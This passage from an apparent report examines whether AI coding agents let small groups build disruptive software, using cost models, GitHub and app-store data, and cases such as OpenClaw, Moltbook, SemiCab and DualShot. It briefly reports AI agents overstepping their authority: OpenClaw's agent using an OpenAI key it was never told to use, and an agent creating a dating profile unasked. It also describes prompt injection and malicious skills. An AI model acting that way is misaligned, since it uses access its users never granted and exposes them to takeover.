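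The researchers tested one application of medium complexity, using a method they had designed themselves. That is too little evidence for their conclusion that people who aren't developers could do the same, and a beginner might well have believed the tool's first report that the code was verified. The researchers also call the final application bug-free, but testing can only show that they found no more bugs.

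The applications in Vibe Code Bench are useful additional evidence because the models get no finished product to copy. But most are familiar kinds of software, and someone else has already specified what each should do. Sumner's history with Bun may be a better guide to original work. His first version took a year, and he then had more than four years of bug reports and new tests to guide the 11-day translation.

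Because these builds aren't original products, they are weaker evidence that AI helps people invent things. But a small group can disrupt a market with a copy, and there is already proof of demand for an existing product. If a competent engineer can reproduce most of an expensive program for $1,100, the company that sells it may have to respond. Whether people use such copies is a separate question.

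### What a fair test would record

A fair test would start with a list of products, including original ones, and a standard that each must meet. People with different levels of skill would then try to build them, and the researchers would publish every attempt. Malo and colleagues propose recording human time, model charges, checking, hosting and later maintenance, and counting a product as a viable replacement only if it meets the standard and costs less than buying one. Their formula for the full cost is roughly

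cost of building = writing + checking + switching over + (hosting + upkeep) × months + expected cost of failures.

Published accounts mostly give the model charges, which are only part of the first two terms. Sumner mentions three hours of preparation and says he monitored the agents for most of the 11 days, but he gives no total for his own time. Researchers should record hours as people work, because developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. Sumner's estimate of how long the work would have taken by hand could be just as wrong.

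The cost of a working application also includes the failed attempts. Suppose an agent can build an application for $0.41, checking each application costs $15, and half of them work. Each working application then costs about $31, including less than a dollar for building, so cheaper checking would reduce the total much more than cheaper models would.

Measuring upkeep would require the researchers to return after six months or a year to see whether the product still worked and who was maintaining it. Suppose a small firm pays $200 a month for a booking program, or $4,800 over two years. Building its own would take $40 in model charges and 30 hours of staff time at $50 an hour. Hosting would then cost $20 a month, and fixing problems would take three staff hours a month. Over two years the total would be $5,620, more than the price of buying, even though model charges make up less than 1% of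 it. An agent that halved the time spent on fixes would reduce the total to $3,820, while eliminating the model charges would save only $40.

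## What data on released software show

A test build ends once the software runs, so it doesn't measure whether people want the software. Records from code-sharing sites and app stores cover the later stages, from finished code to published products and their first users. According to these records, people with AI tools write far more code and release somewhat more software, but total use of new products has not risen.

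### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through the three generations of tools. They identified Copilot users from Microsoft's internal records and users of other agents from traces in public projects, such as an instruction file that Claude Code reads.

They compare each adopter's activity with that of a developer who never adopted the tool, measured over the same weeks one year earlier. A comparison within the same year could mislead, because some apparent non-users may be using AI privately and the rest may be less active programmers. The comparison developer must also have submitted work on the matching date, so that both were active.

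Suppose a developer made 4 commits a week before adopting Claude Code in August 2025 and 9 a week afterwards, an increase of 125%. The developer matched with her also made 4 a week before August 2024, and 4.4 afterwards, an increase of 10%. The estimated effect for this pair is the difference, 115 percentage points.

The table shows the average effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a project.

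| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside a person | Agents working alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | 30% |

Commits rise by about 40% with autocomplete, about 140% when interactive agents are added, and about 180% with all three generations of tools. With all three, projects rise by only about 50% and releases by about 30%. No single group of developers had all of these gains, because the autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022 and the others from people who adopted agents in 2025.

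The commit figures also overstate the growth in total output, because they average each developer's percentage change. With interactive agents, commits rose 217% among the least active quarter of developers, who had made about 0.4 a week, and 62% among the most active quarter, who had made about 21. Weighting the four groups by their commits gives an increase of about 70% in the total, compared with 109% for the average developer.

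Because the estimate for releases is a percentage change, it covers only developers who had published at least one release in the 11 weeks before adopting the tool. It leaves out people who released their first product with the help of AI, who matter a great deal to the threshold argument. The result also varies by tool. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while users of Codex and of GitHub's interactive agent showed no clear change.

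Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI to check whether the gains only reflect busy periods. Subscribers to GitHub Pro had a burst of activity that soon faded. Developers who adopted Docker, which packages programs so that they run the same way on different computers, were still making 23% more commits after 21 to 30 weeks. Some of that increase may be a real productivity gain from Docker, but even if all of it were bias, most of the 109% increase for interactive agents would remain.

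### The elasticity of 0.25

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a version of the weak-link formula, in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They fitted it to the autocomplete results because autocomplete helps only with writing code. They applied the formula five times, from lines of code up to releases, and got the best fit with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 and a weight of 0.75 on the previous stage's output.

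With those values, 228% more lines of code should lead to 54% more changed files (the observed gain was 51%), 30% more commits (36% observed), 19% more pull requests (11%), 13% more projects (14%) and 9% more releases (10%). The fit is good, but the model assumes that the elasticity is the same at every stage, and the economists call it highly stylized.

In this model, even unlimited code would raise releases by less than 10%, but interactive agents raised them by 20%. Demirer and colleagues think agents exceeded this prediction because they also help with later stages, for example by summarizing changes for reviewers. Small groups could therefore eventually gain more from AI than the elasticity of 0.25 implies, if agents take over more of the work that currently holds releases back.

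### More apps, but no more use

Public data confirm that people are publishing more code. Malo and colleagues report that developers uploaded code to GitHub 80% more often in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, whereas uploads had previously grown by an average of 15% a year. They also counted new packages, which are code released for other programmers to use. On the main site for Rust packages, annual growth in new packages rose from 19% to 123% after coding agents arrived in early 2025. On the main site for Python packages, it rose from 1% to 23%, which only brought it back to near the 26% rate from before ChatGPT.

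App stores are closer to ordinary users. Demirer and colleagues counted new products in four marketplaces.

| Marketplace | New products a month before the change | New products a month in spring or mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 |
| Google Play | About 42,000 (January 2025), after years of decline | About 60,000 |
| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 (2023) | About 13,000 |
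| SourceForge | No acceleration | No acceleration |

The number of new Apple apps rose sharply during 2025, as coding agents spread, but growth on the Chrome Web Store began in 2024. Demirer and colleagues suggest that browser extensions are simple enough for autocomplete to have helped before agents did. Google Play had more than 120,000 new apps a month in mid-2020, before AI coding tools were common, and only about half as many by mid-2026. A large number of new apps is therefore not in itself evidence of a new kind of disruption.

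Demirer and colleagues then added up how much people used each month's new products in the first three months after release. They measured use by ratings on Apple's store and by downloads on Google Play and the Chrome Web Store. They had no usage data for SourceForge. Total use was roughly flat on Apple's store and Google Play. It fell on the Chrome Web Store, but that decline began before coding agents became common.

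New products also became more likely to have almost no users. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than 10 downloads rose from 18% to 31%. Demirer and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that people are switching to new apps that suit them better.

That conclusion is too strong, because the number of apps that attract a modest audience can rise even as their share falls. If new Apple apps had doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the share with at least 10 ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least 10 ratings would have risen from 8,400 to 11,200. Some people could have found a better app even though total use stayed the same.

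The economists leave open two explanations for the flat totals. The additional apps may be poor, either because their makers still have to test and improve them or because easier coding attracts weaker ideas. Or the apps may be as good as earlier ones but hard to find, since search results and people's attention don't grow with the number of apps. The sample also covers barely a year of widespread agent use, so good apps may need more time.

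Better data could show whether the apps are poor or just hard to find. Most people who install a poor app should soon stop using it. If the apps are hard to find, the few people who find them should keep using them, and their user numbers should grow after the first three months. This matters for small groups because better agents could improve poor apps, but they would also make each app harder to find by helping everyone else publish too.

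### Experience, complexity and better models

Other studies find smaller gains or hidden drawbacks. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti et al. (2026) estimated how much code AI had written, not just who had an AI tool. They trained a program to recognize AI-written functions (small, self-contained blocks of code). For human examples, they mostly used functions from 2018, before capable models existed. For AI examples, they had one model describe each human function in English and another write a new function from the description.

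They then applied the program to the work of 160,097 Python developers. By the end of 2024, AI was writing an estimated 29% of the Python functions published by developers in the United States. Comparing each American developer's output over time, they estimated that going from no AI use to 29% raised commits by 3.6%. The same increase in AI use was associated with 2.7% more new combinations of software libraries, a sign that developers were trying unfamiliar kinds of work.

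Experienced developers accounted for all of the increase in commits. At the same level of AI use, their output rose by 6.2%, while beginners showed no statistically significant gain. Yet developers who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced. Daniotti et al. suggest that experienced people notice mistakes in AI-written code faster. This counts against the idea that AI turns large numbers of newcomers into capable builders, but the data end before agents became common.

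*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) tracked open-source projects before and after they first accepted pull requests written by AI agents, and compared them with similar projects that had accepted none. In 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI tools, commits rose by 36% and lines added by 77%. In 117 projects that already used an AI code editor, neither changed much on average. Agents may also make software harder to maintain.

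In both groups, a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by roughly 39%, and automatic warnings about possible faults rose by about 18%. Some of these differences had begun before the agents arrived, so the agents may not have caused all of them. If the agents did cause most of the differences, a small group could build quickly at first and then slow down as its code became harder to change, though that would do little to stop a project that needs to work for only a month.

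Buying a better model may not help much either, at least for routine work. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) examines what happened when a US export-control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026. Most users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of coding ability. Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

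When developers had access to Fable 5, the share of pull requests they merged (added to the project) within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher (95% interval −1.4 to 4.3). But the share couldn't have risen much, because it was already above 90%. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developer who wrote the pull request also merged it 95% of the time, usually without anyone else's approval. Developers may well merge their own mediocre code, so this measure could miss a large improvement in quality.

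The number of merged pull requests has no such limit. In a separate comparison, developers who switched to newer models merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who did not, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more. If 2.4% were the true gain from each upgrade, eight upgrades, the number Hua lists for February to September 2026, would compound to a gain of about 21%. The estimate is too imprecise to distinguish that gain from none.

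Some upgrades may matter more than others. Demirer and colleagues found that the increase in commits among the earliest users of Claude Code was stable for months, then grew sharply after Opus 4.5 appeared in November 2025. Hua also suspects that developers mostly give agents tasks that older models can already do. A group attempting something much harder might benefit more from the best model than these developers did.

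### Building instead of buying

App stores can't record the use of software that people build for themselves. Malo and colleagues ask when an organization would do better to build a tool than to buy one. The drawbacks of buying include the price, the work of connecting the product to other systems and administering it, and the difficulty of leaving the supplier later. Building requires the checking and upkeep described earlier, but the organization has to build only the functions it needs. For example, someone who uses an image editor only to crop pictures and remove backgrounds doesn't need to reproduce the rest of Photoshop.

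A customer with a credible plan to build its own software might get a lower price from its supplier without writing any code. In the earlier example of a firm that pays $200 a month for a booking program, faster repairs cut the cost of building and running its own to $3,820 over two years. The supplier would have to lower its price to about $159 a month to match that.

In a McKinsey survey with 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026, 32% of respondents said their organization had skipped buying at least one software product or added feature because it could make its own version with coding agents. This is evidence that some organizations have changed their purchasing decisions, but it doesn't show how large the skipped purchases were. Skipping a $10 screen recorder counts the same as skipping a million-dollar accounting system. McKinsey also did not check whether the replacements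 worked.

Results from the 2026 Stack Overflow survey of developers were more modest. Of the 13,338 respondents who build software for use inside their organizations, 77.3% said they make small scripts, and only 18.6% said they were replacing paid suppliers. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, so comparing their percentages can't show a trend.

In the wider market, Malo and colleagues found little sign that firms were switching from buying software to building their own. Packaged software rose from 46.3% of American software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that firms built for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. These figures are weak evidence against a switch, because official statisticians value in-house software by what firms pay their developers. If the same employees use AI to build twice as many tools, the recorded investment stays the same.

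Free alternatives to commercial products are becoming more common. A search for open-source alternatives to 12 products found 575 candidates, a third of them created after February 2025, although some may not do the same job. Bruno, one successful alternative, competes with Postman, a tool for testing connections between programs. In data from Homebrew, a service for installing software mainly on Macs, Bruno's yearly installs reached 54% of Postman's in 2026. But Bruno was started before ChatGPT was released, and Postman's installs more than doubled between 2019 and 2026.

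If thousands of departments each replaced a subscription with their own tool, suppliers could suffer badly, but no single small group would have caused it. A small group would more clearly be the cause if it published one free replacement that all those departments adopted. Neither survey distinguishes these cases.

### Are the groups getting smaller?

It is hard to tell from official statistics whether tiny firms now make more of the world's software. The US Census Bureau counted nearly 30 million businesses without employees in 2022, but that count covers every kind of self-employed work, from driving to hairdressing, and predates coding agents. American software publishers employed 652,900 people in August 2026, less than 2% below their 2022 peak, according to Malo and colleagues. That total could hide a shift towards smaller firms if the number of firms had also grown.

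A small sample of open-source projects provides a more direct but very limited comparison. Among the alternatives to commercial products, projects from before ChatGPT had a median of 167 contributors, while newer ones had 4. The older projects have had years longer to attract people, so some of the newer ones may yet grow as large.

Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, describes smaller teams as an obvious first step for organizations that use AI tools, because small teams have fewer communication problems. This is advice for managers, and the GitHub study behind it did not measure whether teams had become smaller. Researchers would need to follow new software firms over time and compare their staff numbers, sales and effects on competitors.

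### Why trials and usage data disagree

In METR's first trial, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI, while Demirer and colleagues found that people who adopted interactive agents made 109% more commits. Both results could be right, because METR timed tasks that developers had already chosen, whereas the GitHub data count everything people publish in a week. If a tool makes each task take 19% longer but leads someone to spend 20 hours a week on a hobby project instead of 10, that person still completes 68% more work.

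METR's experts also used AI only when the trial allowed it, whereas GitHub users chose whether to adopt the tools, and those who expected to benefit were probably more likely to adopt them. The gains were much larger for people who rarely coded than for those who coded constantly.

Timing matters as well. Many of the agent adopters on GitHub started after METR's first trial had ended, and used newer models.

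The two kinds of evidence agree more closely on finished work. In METR's follow-up, the returning developers took 18% less time per task, enough to complete about 22% more in the same hours. Adopters of interactive agents published 20% more releases. The match is partly luck, because METR's estimate has a wide interval and a release is not the same as a task. Still, it is more plausible that established developers gained around a fifth from these agents than that they slowed down or doubled their output.

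The 3.6% gain that Daniotti et al. found is lower than most trials suggest. They calculate that earlier experiments imply a gain of 6.0% to 15.7% at the same level of AI use. They think errors in detecting AI-written code account for much of the gap. Such errors can make heavy and light users look more alike than they are, which hides some of the difference in their output. Their estimates rose substantially when they corrected for these errors.

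The findings of Daniotti et al. on experience also seem to contradict those of Demirer and colleagues, who found the largest gains among the least active developers. They could both be true, because Daniotti et al. grouped people by years on the site and the GitHub study grouped them by recent activity. A veteran programmer who publishes code once a month would count as less active than a beginner who publishes every day.

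### What flat totals can hide

Demirer and colleagues argue that flat use rules out large benefits to consumers from new blockbuster apps. If ten extra apps a month each attracted 20 million downloads on Google Play, total downloads of new apps would rise noticeably, by 200 million, unless other new apps lost as many. The flat totals are therefore good evidence against a large increase in mass-market successes, at least within the first three months.

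Data on released software cannot rule out that a single successful app has large effects. Suppose that a month's new apps attract 400 million downloads. An app with 4 million would account for 1% of the total, which could easily go unnoticed among the usual monthly changes. The clinic app in the first section had only 200,000 users, or 0.05% of that total, yet it made other patients wait a week longer. Downloads measure how many people have an app, but its effect on outsiders depends on how those people use it.

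To limit the effect of extreme values on the estimates for individual developers, Demirer and colleagues replaced values above the 99th percentile with the value at that percentile before averaging, and did the same at the bottom. This is sensible when a few strange accounts could distort the average, but it also hides exceptional increases. If 999 developers increased their releases by 30% and one increased them a hundredfold, the average increase would be about 40% without the adjustment and roughly 30% with it.

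The marketplaces also leave out websites, private tools and most harmful software. A program like Morris's worm could shut down thousands of computers and not appear in app store download totals.

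## AI-built projects that spread or moved markets

OpenClaw, the best-known AI-built project of 2026, would not have appeared in app-store totals because people install it from GitHub. Peter Steinberger built the prototype in an hour, and the Chinese government restricted OpenClaw's use less than four months after its first release. The other lawful cases in this section are Moltbook; DualShot, a camera app made by a man who can't program; and a claim about freight software that came just before share prices fell.

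### How OpenClaw spread

OpenClaw is an AI agent that runs on its user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can read files, send emails, browse the web and run other programs. The software is free, but it usually depends on a paid AI model such as Claude to decide what to do.

Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, had wanted an assistant like this since April 2025 but assumed the large AI companies would build one. By November he "was annoyed that it didn't exist", he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for OpenClaw*). He connected WhatsApp to Claude Code in about an hour, then spent a few more hours making it accept pictures.

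Soon afterwards, on a trip to Marrakesh, he absent-mindedly sent the agent a voice message, which he had not designed it to handle. The agent worked out the file's format, converted the file, found a key to his OpenAI account, used it to have the message transcribed, and replied. He was impressed, but nobody had told the agent to use that account.

The one-hour figure excludes most of what the prototype depended on. Claude Code did the hard parts, and the agent could use small programs that Steinberger had written over the previous months. He had spent 13 years building a company whose PDF software runs on a billion devices, so other programmers already knew his work. OpenClaw was his 44th AI project (Roytburg, 2026).

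The threshold argument is about how many people can build something, but easier building also lets each person try more often. If each of Steinberger's projects had an independent one-in-44 chance of spreading like OpenClaw, someone who tried 44 times would have about a 64% chance of at least one success, compared with about 9% for someone who had time for only four projects. The one-in-44 figure is surely much too high for most people, since it comes from Steinberger, who is famous only because one of his projects succeeded.

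He published the first version on November 24, 2025, under the name Warelay. It began to spread quickly in January, after he put his own agent in a public chat group where strangers could watch him use it and try to hack it. The agent had been instructed to obey only him, but it had no sandbox to limit what it could access. A popular video maker then promoted the project. He changed the name several times, once after a trademark complaint from Anthropic, and settled on OpenClaw on January 30.

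OpenClaw gained 60,000 stars on GitHub in 72 hours, according to United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine*, and had 247,000 by March 2. A star is a public bookmark, so these counts show interest rather than installations.

Volunteers helped, but Steinberger did most of the core work himself, running four to ten coding agents at once. He made about 6,600 commits in January, or roughly 1,500 a week. In the GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues, the most active quarter of developers made about 21 a week before they adopted interactive agents. Commits vary a lot in size, so he was not necessarily 70 times as productive, but OpenClaw was clearly a small-group project when it spread. After eight months, though, almost 3,000 people had contributed code, according to figures from Steinberger that The AI Corner published.

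### Security problems and official responses

OpenClaw is useful because people give it access to their email, files and accounts, but anyone who takes control of the agent gets the same access. One way to take control is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

At one point, 42,000 copies of OpenClaw were exposed on the internet, and a flaw let an attacker take over a personal installation with a single click, according to Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*, a November 2026 retrospective. Users can also add "skills", packages of instructions that others have written. The company Koi Security checked 2,857 of these and found that 341, or about 12%, were malicious. The project then arranged for VirusTotal, a service that detects malicious files, to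 scan the skills. An OpenClaw maintainer warned that anyone who couldn't use a command line shouldn't use it.

Most of these dangers fall on the users, but a few incidents affected other people. On MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where AI agents act for their owners, the news agency AFP found a profile that used a Malaysian model's photographs without her consent. A computer science student discovered that his agent had created a profile for him there and was screening possible matches, although he hadn't asked it to. These are single incidents, and nobody knows how common such problems were.

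In March 2026, about 15 weeks after the first release, Chinese authorities restricted OpenClaw in government agencies, state-owned companies and banks because of security risks. This was faster than the responses to Napster and Bitcoin. While the central government was warning against OpenClaw, people in Shenzhen queued to have it installed, and several local governments announced support for businesses based on it.

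Companies also disagreed about OpenClaw. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared it to a virus in February, but by May Microsoft was testing a product based on it. Anthropic stopped people from running OpenClaw on their Claude subscriptions. A small group that relies on someone else's AI model can reach millions of people quickly, but the model's owner can change the price or the terms at any time.

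### Copies by larger companies

Nvidia, Google, Perplexity and, later, OpenAI launched their own personal agents, while Xiaomi and LG built theirs directly on OpenClaw, Xataka reports. Meta followed on September 8 with Muse, which attracted more than 500,000 users in its first week. People noticed that some of Muse's files, including the one that describes the agent's personality, were nearly identical to OpenClaw's. Nat Friedman, who runs Meta's AI laboratory, acknowledged that OpenClaw had heavily inspired Muse, according to ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in The Decoder.

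Meta also had what Teece calls complementary assets. *The rise of Meta Muse and Alexandr Wang* (Au, 2026) points out that Meta already had a huge audience and could offer Muse through WhatsApp, which people used every day. Installing OpenClaw, by contrast, required patience with a command line. As with Royal Crown's diet cola, a larger company helped spread a small group's idea.

Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026 and transferred OpenClaw to an independent foundation. Osawa and Drew reported in *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* that volunteers struggled to make it reliable enough for companies. Steinberger wrote a post called "OpenClaw Had a Rough Week" about two releases in April. The foundation has since hired a full-time team.

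Evidence on how many people still use OpenClaw is mixed. In mid-2026 OpenClaw claimed that people were creating 4.5 million new "claws" every week, but one person can create many, so this is a poor measure of the number of users. By the end of August, interest had "cooled off substantially" from its March peak, according to *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026). Version 2.0, released on August 30, was aimed at teams and businesses. It added stronger security controls, but users still had to switch on the sandbox themselves.

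OpenClaw meets the definition of a sudden disruption. Within a year of its first release, the Chinese government had restricted its use in state bodies, and several of the world's largest technology companies had launched products that copied it or were based on it. It is much less certain how much of this would have happened anyway. ChatGPT Agent and Manus already offered paid agents before OpenClaw spread, and Steinberger had expected the large companies to build a personal assistant. He may have brought these products forward by only a few months, and nobody has measured their effect on people who don't use them.

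### Moltbook and its human authors

On January 28, 2026, as OpenClaw was becoming famous, Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network for which AI wrote all the code. AI agents, mostly running on OpenClaw, can post and vote there, while humans are only supposed to read. Posts in which agents seemed to discuss religion, consciousness and secret languages soon attracted worldwide attention.

But Moltbook had no way to check that an AI agent had written a post. Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, got in by copying the commands that agents use. In February the site added a puzzle that language models can read much faster than people, but a person could have an AI model solve it and then post whatever they liked.

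Moltbook's security was also poor. Three days after the launch, the news site 404 Media reported that an unprotected database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. The security company Wiz found that it could read and change all of Moltbook's data, including access keys for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. The site fixed the problem within hours of Wiz's warning.

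The same data showed that Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to only 17,000 people, an average of about 88 each.

Nobody knows how much of the activity on Moltbook came from humans. CNBC reported that posts and comments seemed to result from explicit human instructions, and The Mac Observer found that people had directly intervened to produce most of the widely shared screenshots. In June 2026 Moltbook listed 2,895,874 agents, of which 206,839, or 7%, were "human-verified". That figure doesn't show how much of the activity humans directed, because a verified owner can still tell an agent exactly what to write.

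A cryptocurrency token called MOLT launched alongside the site and rose by more than 1,800% within 24 hours. The rise accelerated after the investor Marc Andreessen followed Moltbook's account on social media. However, a token with few buyers can rise that much on little trading, and many holders may have been unable to sell at the highest price. The people who gained or lost money had also chosen to buy the token.

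One person used AI to build Moltbook. The site attracted worldwide attention, and Meta bought it on March 10, six weeks after the launch, for an undisclosed amount. But it doesn't meet the definition of a sudden disruption, because there is no measured effect on anyone who didn't use the site or buy the token.

### A former karaoke company and freight shares

On February 12, 2026, shares in freight companies fell sharply after Algorhythm Holdings publicized its logistics software, SemiCab. Algorhythm claimed that SemiCab was helping customers handle 300% to 400% more freight without a matching increase in staff. The company had a market value of only $6 million, according to Bloomberg's *Former Karaoke Company Drags Logistics Into the ‘AI Scare Trade’* (2026). It had sold karaoke equipment as The Singing Machine Company until it turned to AI logistics in 2024.

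The table gives the day's falls reported in Bloomberg's article and in SupplyChainBrain's longer version, *Former Karaoke Company Drags Logistics Into the ‘AI Scare Trade’*.

| Shares | Fall on February 12 |
|---|---|
| Russell 3000 Trucking Index (US) | 6.6% |
| C.H. Robinson (US freight broker) | 15% |
| Kuehne + Nagel (Swiss logistics company) | 13% |
| DSV (Danish logistics company) | 11% |
| DHL (German delivery company) | 4.9% |
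| McKesson and Cardinal Health (US drug distributors) | About 4% each |

Bakshi (2026) estimates in *What's Going On With Algorhythm Stock Tuesday?* that the combined loss in market value was $17.4 billion, about 2,900 times what Algorhythm was worth. This figure is a loss on paper from a single sell-off and doesn't show how much of the fall lasted.

SemiCab was far too small to have taken much business from these companies. It was handling thousands of loads a month in India and only beginning to sign up American customers, while C.H. Robinson manages more than 100,000 shipments a day (Dezember and Berger, 2026, *Meet the Former Karaoke Company That Sank Trucking Stocks*). Even 9,000 loads a month would have been only 0.3% of C.H. Robinson's volume. Algorhythm's chief executive, Gary Atkinson, said he was surprised by the announcement's effect.

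Investors may have been looking for a reason to sell. Property shares had begun to fall the day before without any clear cause, and the property companies CBRE and Cushman & Wakefield had their worst daily falls since 2020. Software companies had also suffered. Tiger Brokers' *AI Anxiety Spreads to Freight Sector as $6 Million Firm Topples Giants* describes Wall Street as "hypersensitive" to any hint of a threat from AI. Algorhythm's claim may therefore have determined which shares fell that day without creating the fear that led investors to sell. The fall in drug distributors' shares also fits general nervousness better than worry about SemiCab.

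Algorhythm's own shares rose 30% on Thursday and 222% on Friday, but the rise is not a reliable sign of what investors thought of the software. Asianet Newsable's *Algorhythm Holdings’ Stock Triples On AI Freight Tool Rollout* (2026) reported that people trading the shares were also talking about a short squeeze, in which investors who have bet on a fall must buy the shares to limit their losses. The shares fell the following Tuesday, as Atkinson stressed that the company wanted to collaborate with the freight industry.

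The sell-off was sudden and affected people who had never used SemiCab, so it would count as a disruption if the claim caused it. But the episode is weak evidence about what small groups can do with coding agents. Algorhythm was a listed company with customers in India, its core team may have been larger than ten, and there is no sign that AI tools let it build SemiCab unusually cheaply.

### When belief causes the effect

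The clinic app in the first section harmed other patients only because it worked. The freight shares, by contrast, fell before SemiCab had affected most of the companies, and they could have fallen just as far if its software had been useless.

Shares can fall 15% even if investors think a threat is unlikely. Suppose investors see a 1% chance that AI will halve a freight broker's profits, and they value its shares in proportion to the profits they expect. If an announcement raises their estimate to 30%, expected profits fall from 99.5% of their original level to 85%, and the shares lose about 15% of their value. Investors only need to think that some AI product might succeed, not necessarily SemiCab.

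A small group can alarm investors much more easily than it can build a product that changes an industry. It needs no customers or reliable software, only a claim that reaches people with money at stake. The damage can also be easier to reverse than the damage from fraud, since investors can buy the shares back once they decide the threat was exaggerated, while a fraud victim may never recover the money. But if the share price stays low long enough, the company may cancel investments or cut jobs.

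Coding agents could make such scares more common, because almost any small firm can now produce a convincing demonstration in a few days. They could also make each scare smaller, since investors who have seen many impressive demonstrations come to nothing should react less to the next one.

OpenClaw's effects came partly from people using it and partly from expectations about it. Xataka reports that Apple's Mac mini with extra memory sold out because buyers wanted a small computer to run OpenClaw on. This had a minor but real effect on other customers, who could no longer buy one. Chinese investors looked for companies that might profit from the "lobster trade", named after OpenClaw's mascot, and bought based on what they expected OpenClaw to become.

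### DualShot, an app with an audience waiting

Derrick Downey Jr. is known for videos of the squirrels that visit his porch. He wanted to use one phone to record vertical video for Instagram and TikTok and horizontal video for YouTube at the same time. He had no programming experience, and when he first tried to make an app for this with ChatGPT, the model could not do it.

Downey tried again about a year later, and this time it took three or four months, according to CzechCrunch's *Proslavil se coby muž, co krmí veverky*. He realized that an app could use the phone's whole camera sensor, which normal video recording doesn't, and cut both shapes from it without losing quality. He mostly used Claude and learned to check its work two or three times because its answers were sometimes wrong. He supplied the idea, the testing and a good understanding of what video makers need, while AI did the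 part he couldn't do at all, as with the nurse in the weak-link example.

Derrick Downey Jr. released DualShot Recorder in late March 2026 for $6.99. After about 12 hours it became the most downloaded paid app in Apple's store, and it stayed there for more than a week, CzechCrunch reports. PetaPixel's *DualShot Recorder App Captures Vertical and Horizontal Video at the Same Time* (2026) also ranks it first among paid apps. TheGrio's *Black content creator Derrick Downey Jr.’s ‘DualShot’ hits #1 in app store* (2026) and Digital Camera World's *One app, two aspect ratios* mention only first place among paid photo and video apps. Both rankings could be right, because an app that leads all paid apps also leads its own category.

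Downey had more than three million followers on Instagram and TikTok before he had an app to sell. If one in 200 had bought it, he would have made 15,000 sales, worth about $105,000 before Apple's share. A programmer without an audience could have made the same app and found almost no users, as happens with most new apps. DualShot is good evidence that AI can remove the obstacle of building an app for someone who already has an audience, but it provides little evidence about people who have neither skill nor followers.

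The app doesn't meet the definition of a sudden disruption. It solved a problem for its users, but there is no measured effect on anyone else, such as a fall in sales of the equipment that holds two phones together. The idea was also only partly new, since earlier apps could record from two cameras, though usually in a single picture with one view inside the other.

By June 2026 Downey was also offering subscriptions at $1.99 a month or $9.99 a year, and BGR's *The 5 Best iOS Apps Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) listed DualShot. In October Sheldon Charron, a film and television producer, was selling a rival app, also designed around his own work. *Doubleback*, an article about the app, describes a mode that records the full sensor so the user can later cut wide and upright videos from it. The app also keeps up to two minutes of video from before the user presses record. Once one person has shown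 that such an app sells, others can build something similar, so an early lead may not last.

### The four cases side by side

The table uses the same record as the earlier cases, with a final row for the definition.

| Entry | OpenClaw | Moltbook | SemiCab announcement | DualShot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | One doing most of the work, plus volunteers | One, with an AI assistant | A listed company; number unknown | One |
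| Time | An hour to a prototype; about two months from first release to rapid spread | Building time unknown; worldwide attention within days | Building time unknown; effect within a day of the sell-off's start | 3–4 months, after a failed attempt |
| Money | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Existing parts reused | AI models, Claude Code, messaging apps | AI models, OpenClaw agents | Unknown | AI models, iPhone cameras |
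| Route to users or targets | GitHub, a public chat group, video makers | OpenClaw users, social media, press | Company announcement, financial press | Millions of followers, App Store |
| Measured effect on outsiders | Large companies launched similar products; size of wider effect unknown | None | US trucking index down 6.6% | None |
| Response and its delay | Chinese restrictions after about 15 weeks | Security fix within hours of Wiz's warning | Algorhythm stressed collaboration after 5 days | None known |
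| Sudden disruption? | Yes, though similar products might have come anyway | No | Borderline | No |

The missing amounts in the "Money" row matter because cheap access to AI is a large part of the argument about small groups. Steinberger's recent work is an extreme example of how a count of people can mislead. In trend's interview *Chancen der KI* (2026), he said that about 50 agents were working for him at that moment. According to TechRadar's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens*, he also claimed to have used $10 million of AI computing in one month, which OpenAI paid for. One person with that budget counts as a small group in this report, but very few people could copy him.

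### Predictions that have not come true

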